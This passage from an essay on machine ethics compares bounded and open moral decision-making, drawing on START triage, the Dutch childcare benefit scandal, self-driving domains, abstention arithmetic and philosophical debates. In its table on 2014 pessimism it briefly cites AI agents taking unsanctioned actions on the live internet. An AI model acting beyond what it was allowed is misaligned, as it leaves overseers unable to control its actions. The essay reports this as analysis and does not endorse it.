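Designers can't easily check the first condition, because they would have to search for features that nobody has thought of. Kierans and colleagues describe a 2024 attempt by Kwon and colleagues, who prompted models to extract the salient information from many variations of a scenario. This worked in controlled settings, but Kierans and colleagues argue that it does not generalise to new situations.

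Graff also offers two rough guides. A domain is more likely to be suitable if it belongs to public morality, the standards for how officials and professionals treat the people they serve, and if it doesn't call for discretion. Officials are supposed to treat strangers alike and by known criteria, so much of what matters between friends is irrelevant to their decisions. The decision whether to tell a daughter about her mother's refusal meets neither condition, because it depends on one family's history and on somebody's judgement of it.

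### Disaster triage

Rescuers already sort casualties by formal protocols. A fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed one of the best known, START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), in 1983. The rescuer goes through the same checks for each casualty:

1. Anyone who can walk has low priority.
2. If a casualty isn't breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe needs immediate treatment. Someone who doesn't goes into the category for people who are dead or beyond help.
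3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute, has poor circulation or can't follow simple commands needs immediate treatment.
4. Everyone else can wait a while.

A program could easily apply these rules once somebody supplied the observations. Triage also fits both of Graff's guides, since rescuers should treat strangers alike and have no time for long deliberation. START's list of features is short largely because its designers excluded everything else, including casualties' ages, whether they have children and whether they caused the accident. Excluding these was a moral decision that rescuers don't have to make again at the scene.

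Even the few features START uses have exceptions. Failing to follow a command suggests a serious injury, but not if the casualty is deaf or speaks another language. Someone who can walk may be bleeding internally. In *Does START Triage Work?* (2009), Kahn and colleagues compared the priorities rescuers had assigned to 148 patients after a train crash with how badly hurt the patients turned out to be. The rescuers had given 79 patients too high a priority and 3 too low.

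Triage therefore satisfies Graff's second condition only roughly. People accept its mistakes because most are overcautious and rescuers can recheck casualties later. They might not accept the same error rate from a protocol whose mistakes were permanent. START also leaves some choices open, such as which of two people in immediate danger should get the only ambulance.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

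Decisions about childcare benefits also seem to suit a machine, because Dutch law sets out the requirements and officials should treat all parents alike. For years the Dutch authorities applied that law as if it left no room for discretion.

The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how an official could treat a parent's whole claim as unjustified, stop the benefit and demand the money back if she had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution or some information was missing. Suppose a family received €10,000 and should have paid €2,000 itself, but paid only €1,900. A proportionate correction might reduce the benefit by 5%, or €500. Under the strict rule, the family would owe the full €10,000 because of a €100 shortfall.

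A parent who couldn't repay the debt at once could ask for a personal payment plan, unless officials had labelled her as acting with intent or gross negligence. They sometimes applied this label automatically to any debt above a certain amount, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency. The rule used the size of a debt as evidence of dishonesty, but a small mistake could produce a very large debt, so an honest parent could easily be labelled this way.

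Graff's conditions help explain the failure, because the criteria left out the size of a mistake and the reason for it, so the list of relevant features was far from complete. His guides would have been less useful for predicting it, since the domain belonged to public morality and officials thought the law gave them no discretion. Designers who use the second guide should therefore consider whether the cases call for discretion, whatever the rules allow.

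### The part algorithms played

The benefits agency used a learning model from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month the model calculated the risk of error in new claims and in changes to existing ones, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Many people remember the scandal as a failure of algorithms, but the model did not decide whether anyone was entitled to a benefit.

The model selected almost 93,000 claims from over 80,000 people, including about 26,000 claims for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of these cases. By January 2024, the authorities had recognised about 5,500 of the selected people as victims of the scandal. By March 2026, they had recognised more than 43,000 victims in all, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The model had therefore selected about one in eight of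 the recognised victims, though the true share may be higher because the first figure is two years older. However, insiders claim that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

Other victims came to officials' attention in different ways. For instance, a separate team investigated childcare providers it suspected of fraud, and staff then reviewed the claims of parents who used those providers. According to the ministry's letter, this team did not use the model.

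The agency's study compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. Staff telephoned the parent or a third party in 140 of the first group and 83 of the second. They also flagged more people in the first group for extra checks in future (233 of 600 childcare claims, compared with 186 of 600). The study found no indication that staff treated the model's group more harshly overall. Two outside professors validated the design and the results, but the agency's own staff coded the files, and one of the two comparison groups was unsuitable.

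Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that the model was fair. Staff applied the same strict rules to both groups, and the model determined who had to face them. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A later analysis found that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The model's training examples also included officials' conclusions about people on a watch list. A claim that an official had rejected over a small shortfall could therefore become an example of an incorrect claim.

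In Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), an adviser, Merel Koning, described "a disgraceful process which included a xenophobic algorithm". The regulator's ruling supports the charge of discrimination, although the Dutch House of Representatives later confirmed that a parliamentary inquiry had not examined whether officials intended it. Without the algorithm, officials would have chosen claims in some other way and applied the same rules to them. In the House's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the committee of inquiry lays most of the blame on flawed laws, the treatment of small mistakes as fraud, and the failure of parliament, government and courts to protect people.

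The model handed every case it selected to a person, but this protected parents very little because the person had to follow the same rules. Handing over a case helps only if the person receiving it can consider what the machine left out.

### Operational design domains

Driverless cars have the most developed system for keeping a machine within limits. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a car's operational design domain as the conditions under which its driving system is designed to work. Developers might specify certain streets, a maximum speed, daylight, and no snow or heavy rain.

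The car has to detect when it is about to leave this domain. It can compare its position with a map and its speed with the limit, and its sensors can measure rain and light. Other conditions are harder to monitor. A camera may not detect ice on the road, and a map may not show roadworks that began that morning.

Some cars signal a human driver to take over when conditions change. Under the UN's regulation on automated lane keeping, the car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins stopping on its own. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Cars without a driver have to reach a "minimal risk condition" themselves, usually by pulling over or stopping. Stopping isn't always safe, for example in a tunnel, and pulling over was the wrong response when a woman lay under the Cruise car.

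Fatal mistakes and harmless surprises can also happen entirely within the domain. An operational design domain limits roads, weather and speed, but not what people do there. In Tempe, Uber's car was on a familiar road when it fatally struck a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. A car could confirm that every condition in its specification was met and still lack an adequate description of what was in front of it.

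Limiting the domain also disadvantages people outside it. If a company's driverless service excludes snow and unpaved roads, people in cold or rural areas can't use it, including those who can't drive themselves. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly argue that forbidding machines to act at all would deprive society of benefits such as fewer traffic accidents.

### A worked example of abstention

A machine abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it to a person. Abstaining lets designers put a machine into an open environment without expecting it to handle every case. The care robot, for example, might estimate how familiar each refusal is and call a nurse when one seems unfamiliar.

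In the earlier example of distribution shift, nine refusals in ten were familiar, and the robot got 2% of them wrong. The rest were unfamiliar, and it got 30% of those wrong. Without abstention, it made 48 mistakes in 1,000 refusals. Suppose it now hands over 80% of the unfamiliar refusals, and also 5% of the familiar ones because its estimates aren't perfect.

The system hands over 45 of 900 familiar refusals and 80 of 100 unfamiliar ones. It decides the other 855 familiar cases and 20 unfamiliar ones, which make up 87.5% of the total. With error rates of 2% on familiar cases and 30% on unfamiliar ones, it would make an average of 855 × 2% = 17.1 mistakes on the former and 20 × 30% = 6 on the latter. That is 23.1 mistakes in 875 decisions, or about 2.6%.

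The nurses receive the other 125 cases and will make mistakes too. The robot would have got about 25 of those cases wrong, so handing them over reduces mistakes only if the nurses get less than about 20% of them wrong. If they get 10% wrong, the total falls from 48 mistakes to about 36.

The result depends mainly on how many unfamiliar cases the robot notices. The table assumes that it always hands over 5% of familiar cases.

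| Unfamiliar cases noticed | Cases the robot decides, per 1,000 | Robot's mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 855 | 17.1 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 875 | 23.1 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 905 | 32.1 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 935 | 41.1 | 4.4% |
| None | 955 | 47.1 | 4.9% |

In the last row, the robot's error rate is slightly higher than the 4.8% it had without abstention, because it hands over only easy cases. The nurses would still get 45 calls and might think the system was working.

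A change of ward would also affect the nurses' workload. If half of all refusals were unfamiliar and the robot still noticed 80% of them, it would hand over 425 cases in 1,000 instead of 125. Its own error rate would rise to 6.9%.

### When to hand a case over

The robot needs a threshold for handing cases over, much like the threshold for braking. Let *e* be its probability of error on a case, *r* the nurse's probability of error, *h* the harm of a wrong decision and *k* the cost of interrupting the nurse. Handing over is better when

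*eh* > *rh* + *k*,

which rearranges to

*e* > *r* + *k*/*h*.

If the nurse would be wrong 5% of the time, and an interruption is a twentieth as bad as a wrong decision, the robot should hand over any case it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong.

The robot has to estimate *e* itself. It can use the probability it assigns to its verdict, but a network can assign a high probability even in a case unlike any it was trained on. It can measure how close a case is to its training cases, though two refusals with nearly the same wording may differ in the one fact that matters. It can also compare several separately trained networks, or reword the case and check whether the verdict changes. Disagreement is stronger evidence of risk than agreement is of safety, because all the networks may have missed the same feature.

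### Whether models notice and people can take over

Tests give mixed evidence about whether language models recognise when they lack information. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, left out necessary facts or rested on false premises. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. These models are more than a year old, and most of the questions had nothing to do with ethics.

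Models were good at recognising missing information in the moral vignettes described earlier, which seems to conflict with this result, but in those experiments the researchers had asked them what further information would help. A care robot has to stop without being asked, and it might give a verdict even if it could list what it doesn't know.

Ordinary scoring may explain part of this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than abstaining. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This seems promising for questions with agreed answers, but it is harder to apply to moral cases, where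 test designers would first have to decide which situations were too unfamiliar or incomplete to judge.

People may be poorly prepared for the cases they receive. The operator in Tempe had stopped watching the road. Skill may also decline while a machine does most of the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting growths isn't a moral skill. Still, a nurse who sees only the hardest refusals gets little practice with ordinary ones, and people may learn from that practice to notice what is odd about a particular refusal.

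Unfamiliar cases can also arrive together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. A hospital with enough nurses to handle 125 calls per 1,000 refusals could face a similar backlog if its pharmacy changed the colour of every tablet overnight.

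### Who draws the boundary

Critics can object that a machine in a limited domain doesn't make the most important moral judgement. People decided that age doesn't count in triage and that a small unpaid contribution could cancel a whole benefit. The machine only applies such decisions, so its success within the domain may reflect their judgement more than its own.

One reply is that people work within boundaries too. Rescuers and benefits officials follow triage protocols and laws that others wrote, but they still make moral decisions in individual cases. An institution can consider the boundary with more time and expertise than anyone has at the scene, and revise it when it causes harm.

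Limiting the robot's domain and handing over the remaining cases doesn't show that the boundary is safe, because somebody has to judge whether each new case falls inside it. The institution can't make that judgement in advance for every case. If the robot makes it, the robot again needs to recognise relevant features that nobody listed. If a nurse checks every case, the robot saves her little work.

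Revision can also be very slow. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, began to consider proportionality in its review of repayment demands only in 2019, after years of strict application. The committee of inquiry found that some errors in the law had lasted almost two decades. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) is more favourable and concludes that the rule of law mechanisms did eventually work. Both assessments may be right, but the correction came too late for families who had already lost their homes or jobs.

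A boundary may also be hard to challenge for the people it affects. *Netherlands* (2026), a legal analysis of automated decisions, explains that an authority's choice to use an automated system does not count as a "decision" under Dutch administrative law. A parent can challenge the verdict in her own case before an administrative court, but has to go to a civil court to challenge the use of the system.

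Designers could make revision faster by building it into the machine. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a design with a separate moral module that determines which kinds of action are permissible. Another component chooses an action that serves the machine's goal, and a guard blocks the action if it breaks the module's constraints. Each of the module's rules treats a type of fact as a reason for or against a type of action. A moral advisor, who may be a single overseer or a committee, reviews the machine's behaviour in particular cases and supplies reasons that are used to update the rules.

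If the care robot tried to persuade a fasting patient to take her tablet, for example, the advisor could add that a religious fast is a reason to accept a refusal. The hospital could make that change in a day, without waiting for a court. But the advisor can correct only mistakes that somebody reports, and a patient who gives in and takes the tablet may never complain.

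## How the claim is usually qualified, and which qualifications hold

People who say that machines can decide bounded moral cases but not open ones usually add a qualification. They may say that machines decide only in a functional sense, that the limits are those of today's technology, or that people do little better. They may also require prior agreement on what is right, or warn that a machine's ability to decide is no reason to use it. Some of these qualifications change what the claim predicts, while others change only what to call the machine.

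### Only functionally

Functional morality sets aside a machine's inner life, and some philosophers think this leaves out something essential. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Véliz argues that a zombie couldn't be a moral agent, because an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone, and a being that feels nothing can't value anything or act for a moral reason.

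One of her examples is a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She argues that the strain on the person's arms doesn't give the robot a reason to help, because the robot has no desire to relieve the strain and no idea how it feels. The robot is only following an instruction, which it can't question. For-profit colleges in the United States use algorithms to find customers among people who live in the poorest areas and have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, and the algorithms can't assess whether this is decent.

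The argument that a being without feelings can't act for moral reasons is about agency. It could be sound even if every verdict the care robot reached were right. But Véliz also predicts that no machine will identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. For her, Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are therefore a single category. Evidence can count against her prediction because it is about the quality of decisions.

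Some evidence from bounded cases already counts against Véliz's prediction that machines without feelings will make poor moral decisions. MedEthEx has no feelings, but it can apply a principle that the Andersons believe reflects a consensus among ethicists. Véliz could reply that people identified the problem for it, so her prediction could still hold in open environments. Yet the known failures in open environments don't clearly come from a lack of feeling. Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's past positions, and language models changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a dilemma. Her prediction would gain support if machines matched people on questions of promises and fairness but did worse wherever pain or grief mattered.

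Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it. This is out of date as a description of behaviour, because users give language models reasons in ordinary words and the models' verdicts often change accordingly. She can still deny that the models treat them as reasons.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the argument about agency. She examines four capacities that moral agents need and argues that none of them requires consciousness:

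- **Intentional action** depends on beliefs, desires and intentions. Somebody can believe that Switzerland is a country without any feeling that goes with the belief.
- **Moral concepts** can be usable without the experience behind them. An agent that has never felt pain can still know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons** means noticing what is relevant, counting it for or against an action, and deciding differently when the reasons differ.
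- **Moral understanding** includes the ability to explain why an act is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about a similar one.

Véliz requires only that an agent have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not that it have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that moral understanding depends less on people's own experience than this suggests. People can't learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, and they know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine its suffering. The octopus example doesn't settle the question, because everyone who makes that judgement has felt some pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her argument is partly speculative. She aims mainly to shift the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

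She doesn't claim that today's systems are moral agents. By her standard, a robot that fails to notice that a patient is confused falls short whether or not it is conscious. Her account therefore makes moral sensitivity matter more, since a machine's lack of an inner life doesn't excuse its mistakes.

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the nature of ethics instead. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam stops treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If Adam continues it, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well.

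Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. An app could sensibly work out mortgage repayments, because anyone could do that sum for the borrower, but the decision about Adam's father is Adam's own. If he comes to regret it, he will regret what he did, and having taken the best advice available won't console him. Sparrow adds that moral advice gets some of its force from the life of the person who gives it, so advice about ending treatment is most valuable from someone who has faced the same choice. In Sparrow's view, a machine could offer at best a "shallow simulacrum of ethics".

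In this story the app's advice is as good as the experts', so Sparrow's complaint is about who must make the decision and live with it, not about the quality of the verdict. Quality becomes an issue only if the right answer depends on something the app doesn't know, such as a promise Adam once made to his father, which is the problem of background knowledge again. The complaint also has less force in public roles, because two rescuers who assess the same casualty should assign the same priority, whatever their life histories.

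The qualification "only functionally" is therefore sound, but it weakens the claim only a little. Someone who holds the common view can accept that machines aren't agents, deserve no blame and have no moral authority, and still make the same predictions about the machines' verdicts.

### With current or foreseeable technology

In 2014 Patrick Hew argued that a machine could deserve moral praise only if its rules of behaviour, and the mechanisms that supply those rules, did not come entirely from people. He thought foreseeable technology was unlikely to meet this condition, and concluded that people would remain fully responsible for what machines do. That year Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics might make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, given the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Sparrow cites Brundage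 for the view that people can't decide in advance what a machine should do in every circumstance, or program it to recognise dilemmas as they arise.

| Out of reach in 2014 | Systems in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules that don't come entirely from people (Hew) | Nobody writes out a language model's verdicts as rules, but people choose its training text and the procedure that turns the text into behaviour. |
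| Settling the right action in advance for every circumstance (Brundage) | This is still out of reach, but a system that learns doesn't need a finished list of answers. |
| Recognising dilemmas as they arise (Brundage) | Models can list most of the considerations in a written dilemma. They are less dependable when the wording doesn't mark what matters or nobody asks. |
| Guaranteeing ethical behaviour (Brundage) | This is still out of reach, as the agents' unsanctioned actions on the live internet showed. |

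Hew's condition probably still excludes every existing machine, but it doesn't limit how good a machine's verdicts can be. It is also unclear what would satisfy the condition. A child gets her conscience from her parents and from a brain she didn't design, yet people praise her once she can reflect on what she has learned. If reflection is what matters, engineers might one day build a machine that meets the condition. But if nothing people make could ever qualify, the word "foreseeable" is misleading, because no future technology would help.

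Machines have improved enough at recognising moral dilemmas, at least written ones, that much of the earlier pessimism is out of date. Brundage's point about guarantees still holds, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a robot that was right 99.9% of the time would still come without a guarantee, and no hospital can guarantee its nurses' behaviour either.

Some writers claim that machine morality has a limit no engineering could remove. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that the halting problem prevents machines that infer their moral principles bottom-up from reproducing human moral reasoning. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

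Turing's proof rules out a single procedure that works in every case, but it doesn't rule out one that works in all the cases a robot will meet. MedEthEx needs only a few comparisons, so it always stops. In an open case, a robot that has no answer after ten seconds can stop and call a nurse. The proof also doesn't by itself show a difference between machines and people. That would require the further premise that human judgement does something no program could do, which Turing's result doesn't establish.

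The qualification about technology holds for perception, background knowledge and picking out what is relevant, since machines have improved at all three and may improve further. But it needs a date, because otherwise a defender can blame any failure on current machines and expect the next generation to succeed, and no result could count against the claim.

### Compared with humans

Machines don't get tired or favour their friends, and some machine ethicists have concluded that they could judge better than people. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as flawless moral saints, but a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that "better" requires a standard of moral truth. Perhaps there are no moral truths, or people can't know them. Unless people know them in advance, a machine's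 consistency is no benefit, because the machine may be consistently wrong.

Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, finds this reply unsatisfactory because such sceptical theories are debatable and don't rule out that machines could help people reason better. Some mistakes are also detectable without a complete theory of morality. If a nurse judges the same refusal twice and gives opposite answers, one of them is wrong. If she did this with 10 of 100 refusals, each judged twice, she would have made at least 10 mistakes in 200 judgements.

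Whether machines are good enough at moral decisions depends a great deal on which human judge they have to match. An ideal judge knows every relevant fact and gives each its proper weight. No person can do this in an open environment, so it is no special criticism of machines that they can't either. A machine can match the ideal judge in a bounded case, because the ideal verdict there is the right answer by the standard its designers have fixed.

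The average person is an easier standard to meet, though the result depends on the test. In experiments by Kilov and colleagues, older models compared well with untrained people when the wording made clear what mattered, and less well when it didn't.

Training in philosophy made no clear difference in those experiments, so experts in ethics may not set a higher standard. An experienced nurse who knows the ward and its patients would probably be harder to match than a professor of ethics. The best human judge of what to do about the daughter's request for a message may be a family friend with no relevant training.

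The choice of standard can reverse a ranking. Suppose people judge 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and researchers score machines by how often they agree with people. A machine that copies every human verdict scores 100, while one that makes no mistakes scores 80 and ranks lower. Delphi's score, which measured agreement with crowd workers, has this weakness.

A hospital should compare the robot with whoever would otherwise make the decision. If the robot misjudges 8% of refusals, day nurses 5% and exhausted night staff 12%, the robot is a worse judge than the day nurses but a better one than the night staff. The qualification therefore holds only if it specifies which people the robot is being compared with.

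### Given agreement on what is right

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that people who reason carefully in a free society will go on holding different moral views. He attributed this "reasonable pluralism" to the "burdens of judgement", such as complicated evidence and the different experiences that lead people to weigh it differently. If he was right, designers who wait for a moral theory that everyone accepts will never get one.

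Catrin Misselhorn's solution depends on whom the machine affects. A household or care robot that affects only its user can follow that user's values. She suggests that a care robot's software could learn how its user weighs privacy against risks to health. One person may want the robot to call for help if she hasn't moved for an hour, while another would rather take the risk than have it watch her all day. Misselhorn recommends such a system only for people who can make basic decisions about their lives but need physical help to live at home.

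A driverless car affects people who never chose to ride in it, so Misselhorn thinks it should follow laws that bind everyone. Democracies already pass laws on questions that divide their citizens, such as abortion, and most people accept the result even if they preferred a different law.

She recognises that this is harder for machines. Laws on such questions usually set limits and let people choose within them, whereas a machine may need a definite answer for every case. An individual driver might save a child rather than an elderly man. A law that required every car to do the same would seem to discriminate by age, so a choice that people tolerate in individuals could be wrong as public policy.

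The line between private and public uses isn't always clear either. If a patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that could spread, her choice puts the whole ward at risk. A robot that had learned to respect her choices above everything else would follow her values despite that risk.

Agreement on a rule also doesn't ensure agreement on every case it covers. In an example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, a couple have been drinking at home and the man becomes violent. The woman tries to escape by car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and prevents the engine from starting. Nearly everyone supports laws against drunk driving, and the device applies its rule correctly, yet many people would want the engine to start.

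Accepted standards also change. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a ban on assisted suicide services, so a program that gave correct advice on the law before the ruling would have been wrong after it.

The qualification holds in a weaker form. The claim about machines requires only a standard that the user or a legitimate public process has settled, not universal agreement. "Right" then means right by that standard, which may be unjust. As Sparrow notes, the history of slavery shows that both the majority and the law can be wrong about ethics.

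### Able does not mean advisable

Even if a machine can make a moral decision well, people may have good reasons not to let it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents and reject all of them.

| Reason for building them | Objection |
|---|---|
| They are inevitable. | A machine can work in a moral setting without making moral decisions. |
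| They will prevent harm. | Safety features do this already, such as the guard on a lawnmower. |
| Complex machines are unpredictable. | People can restrict where such machines operate. |
| They will increase public trust. | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. |
| They will refuse immoral orders. | It is often unclear which orders are immoral, and refusing them limits people's freedom. |
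| They will judge better than people. | Nobody has the standard needed to show this, and people may lose their own moral skills. |
| They will teach people about morality. | Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. |

One argument that moral machines aren't inevitable uses the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Corti informs the operator, who still decides what to do, so the program has no moral role even though lives depend on the call.

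*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from several machine ethicists, who speak for themselves and often disagree. The philosopher Fabio Fossa argues that people can't always choose whether to give a machine a moral role. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task also hands over its moral part. The example of Corti is compatible with this argument because Corti automates only the detection of symptoms. Even so, setting the threshold for Corti's alarm involves a moral judgement, as does setting the threshold for a car's brakes.

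The Andersons would keep people involved where the ethics is in dispute. They consider it an advantage that machines can't bear responsibility, because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. Adam Poulsen defends moral machines in healthcare because there are too few carers, but only if the machines have "limited moral freedom", meaning they make moral decisions only in predetermined situations. He would exclude surgical robots, because a robot that changed its plan for ethical reasons during an operation could injure the patient. Alan Winfield, who built robots with consequence engines, values the research as science but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

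The objections about safety and complexity pose a dilemma for machine ethicists. Ordinary safety features seem to be enough if designers can foresee every situation, and relying on the machine's moral reasoning is risky if they can't. But in some cases designers know all the relevant features and can't settle every combination in advance. A machine that weighs those features could be useful there, because an ordinary safety feature such as a lawnmower guard would not be enough.

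Herzog accepts most of the critique for the sake of argument and adds risks of his own. He imagines a chief executive who runs a company through software copies of her moral views. A human manager might refuse to carry out a harmful policy, but the copies would never challenge her, and they would let her make far more decisions than she could alone. He also imagines a "moral calculator" available to everyone. He expects that people would use it without question to save time, and that their moral thinking would shrink to whatever it covers. These are thought experiments and don't show how likely either outcome is. But better performance alone wouldn't make the copies safe, because they would be dangerous even if they reproduced the executive's judgement perfectly.

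Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025) that people should keep making some decisions themselves, even if machines without consciousness meet all the usual criteria for moral agency. Such machines would lack feelings and might lack the moral status that people have, and she thinks these differences matter when a decision involves relationships or responsibility. For example, a grieving family might reasonably want the doctor who decided to stop treatment to be someone who could feel how serious the decision was and answer to them for it.

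In *A neo‑aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) use Aristotelian ethics to assess both the original critique and a rebuttal by Formosa and Ryan. The worry about lost skills carries particular weight in that tradition because Aristotle thought people learn to live well by making moral choices themselves.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots advertised as having ethical reasoning skills, but would allow academic research to continue. A company could avoid such a ban by dropping the claim from its advertising. General-purpose language models already give moral advice, though few people buy them for that. A rule limiting what a machine may decide would be harder to evade than one based on its advertising.

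This qualification holds in full. Even if a robot's judgement passes a test, a hospital should ask other questions before using the robot, including who will be responsible for its mistakes and whether nurses will keep up their own skills.

### The claim restated

With the qualifications that hold, the common view becomes two claims. In a bounded case, where people have described the situation correctly and settled the standard, a machine can decide at least as reliably as the person who would otherwise decide, even when the case combines features in a way nobody has judged before. In an open environment, the machines of 2026 are less reliable than that person, mainly because they more often miss relevant features that nobody has pointed out. Neither claim implies anything about consciousness or blame, or that a machine should be used.

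Researchers could test the claim about bounded cases by giving a robot and a group of nurses the same correctly completed forms, covering combinations the robot hadn't learned from. If suitably designed robots kept making more mistakes than the nurses by the agreed standard, the claim would be false.

The claim about open environments has weaker support, since much of the evidence comes from older models or written stories. A hospital could test it by giving robots and nurses unedited records and live conversations on wards new to both. Reviewers would later judge each decision without knowing who had made it, using only what was knowable at the time. If nurses were wrong in 10% of cases and robots in 15%, the hospital would need about 700 cases for each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the robots made no more mistakes than the nurses in several such trials, the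 claim would be false for that kind of work, even if the robots felt nothing.
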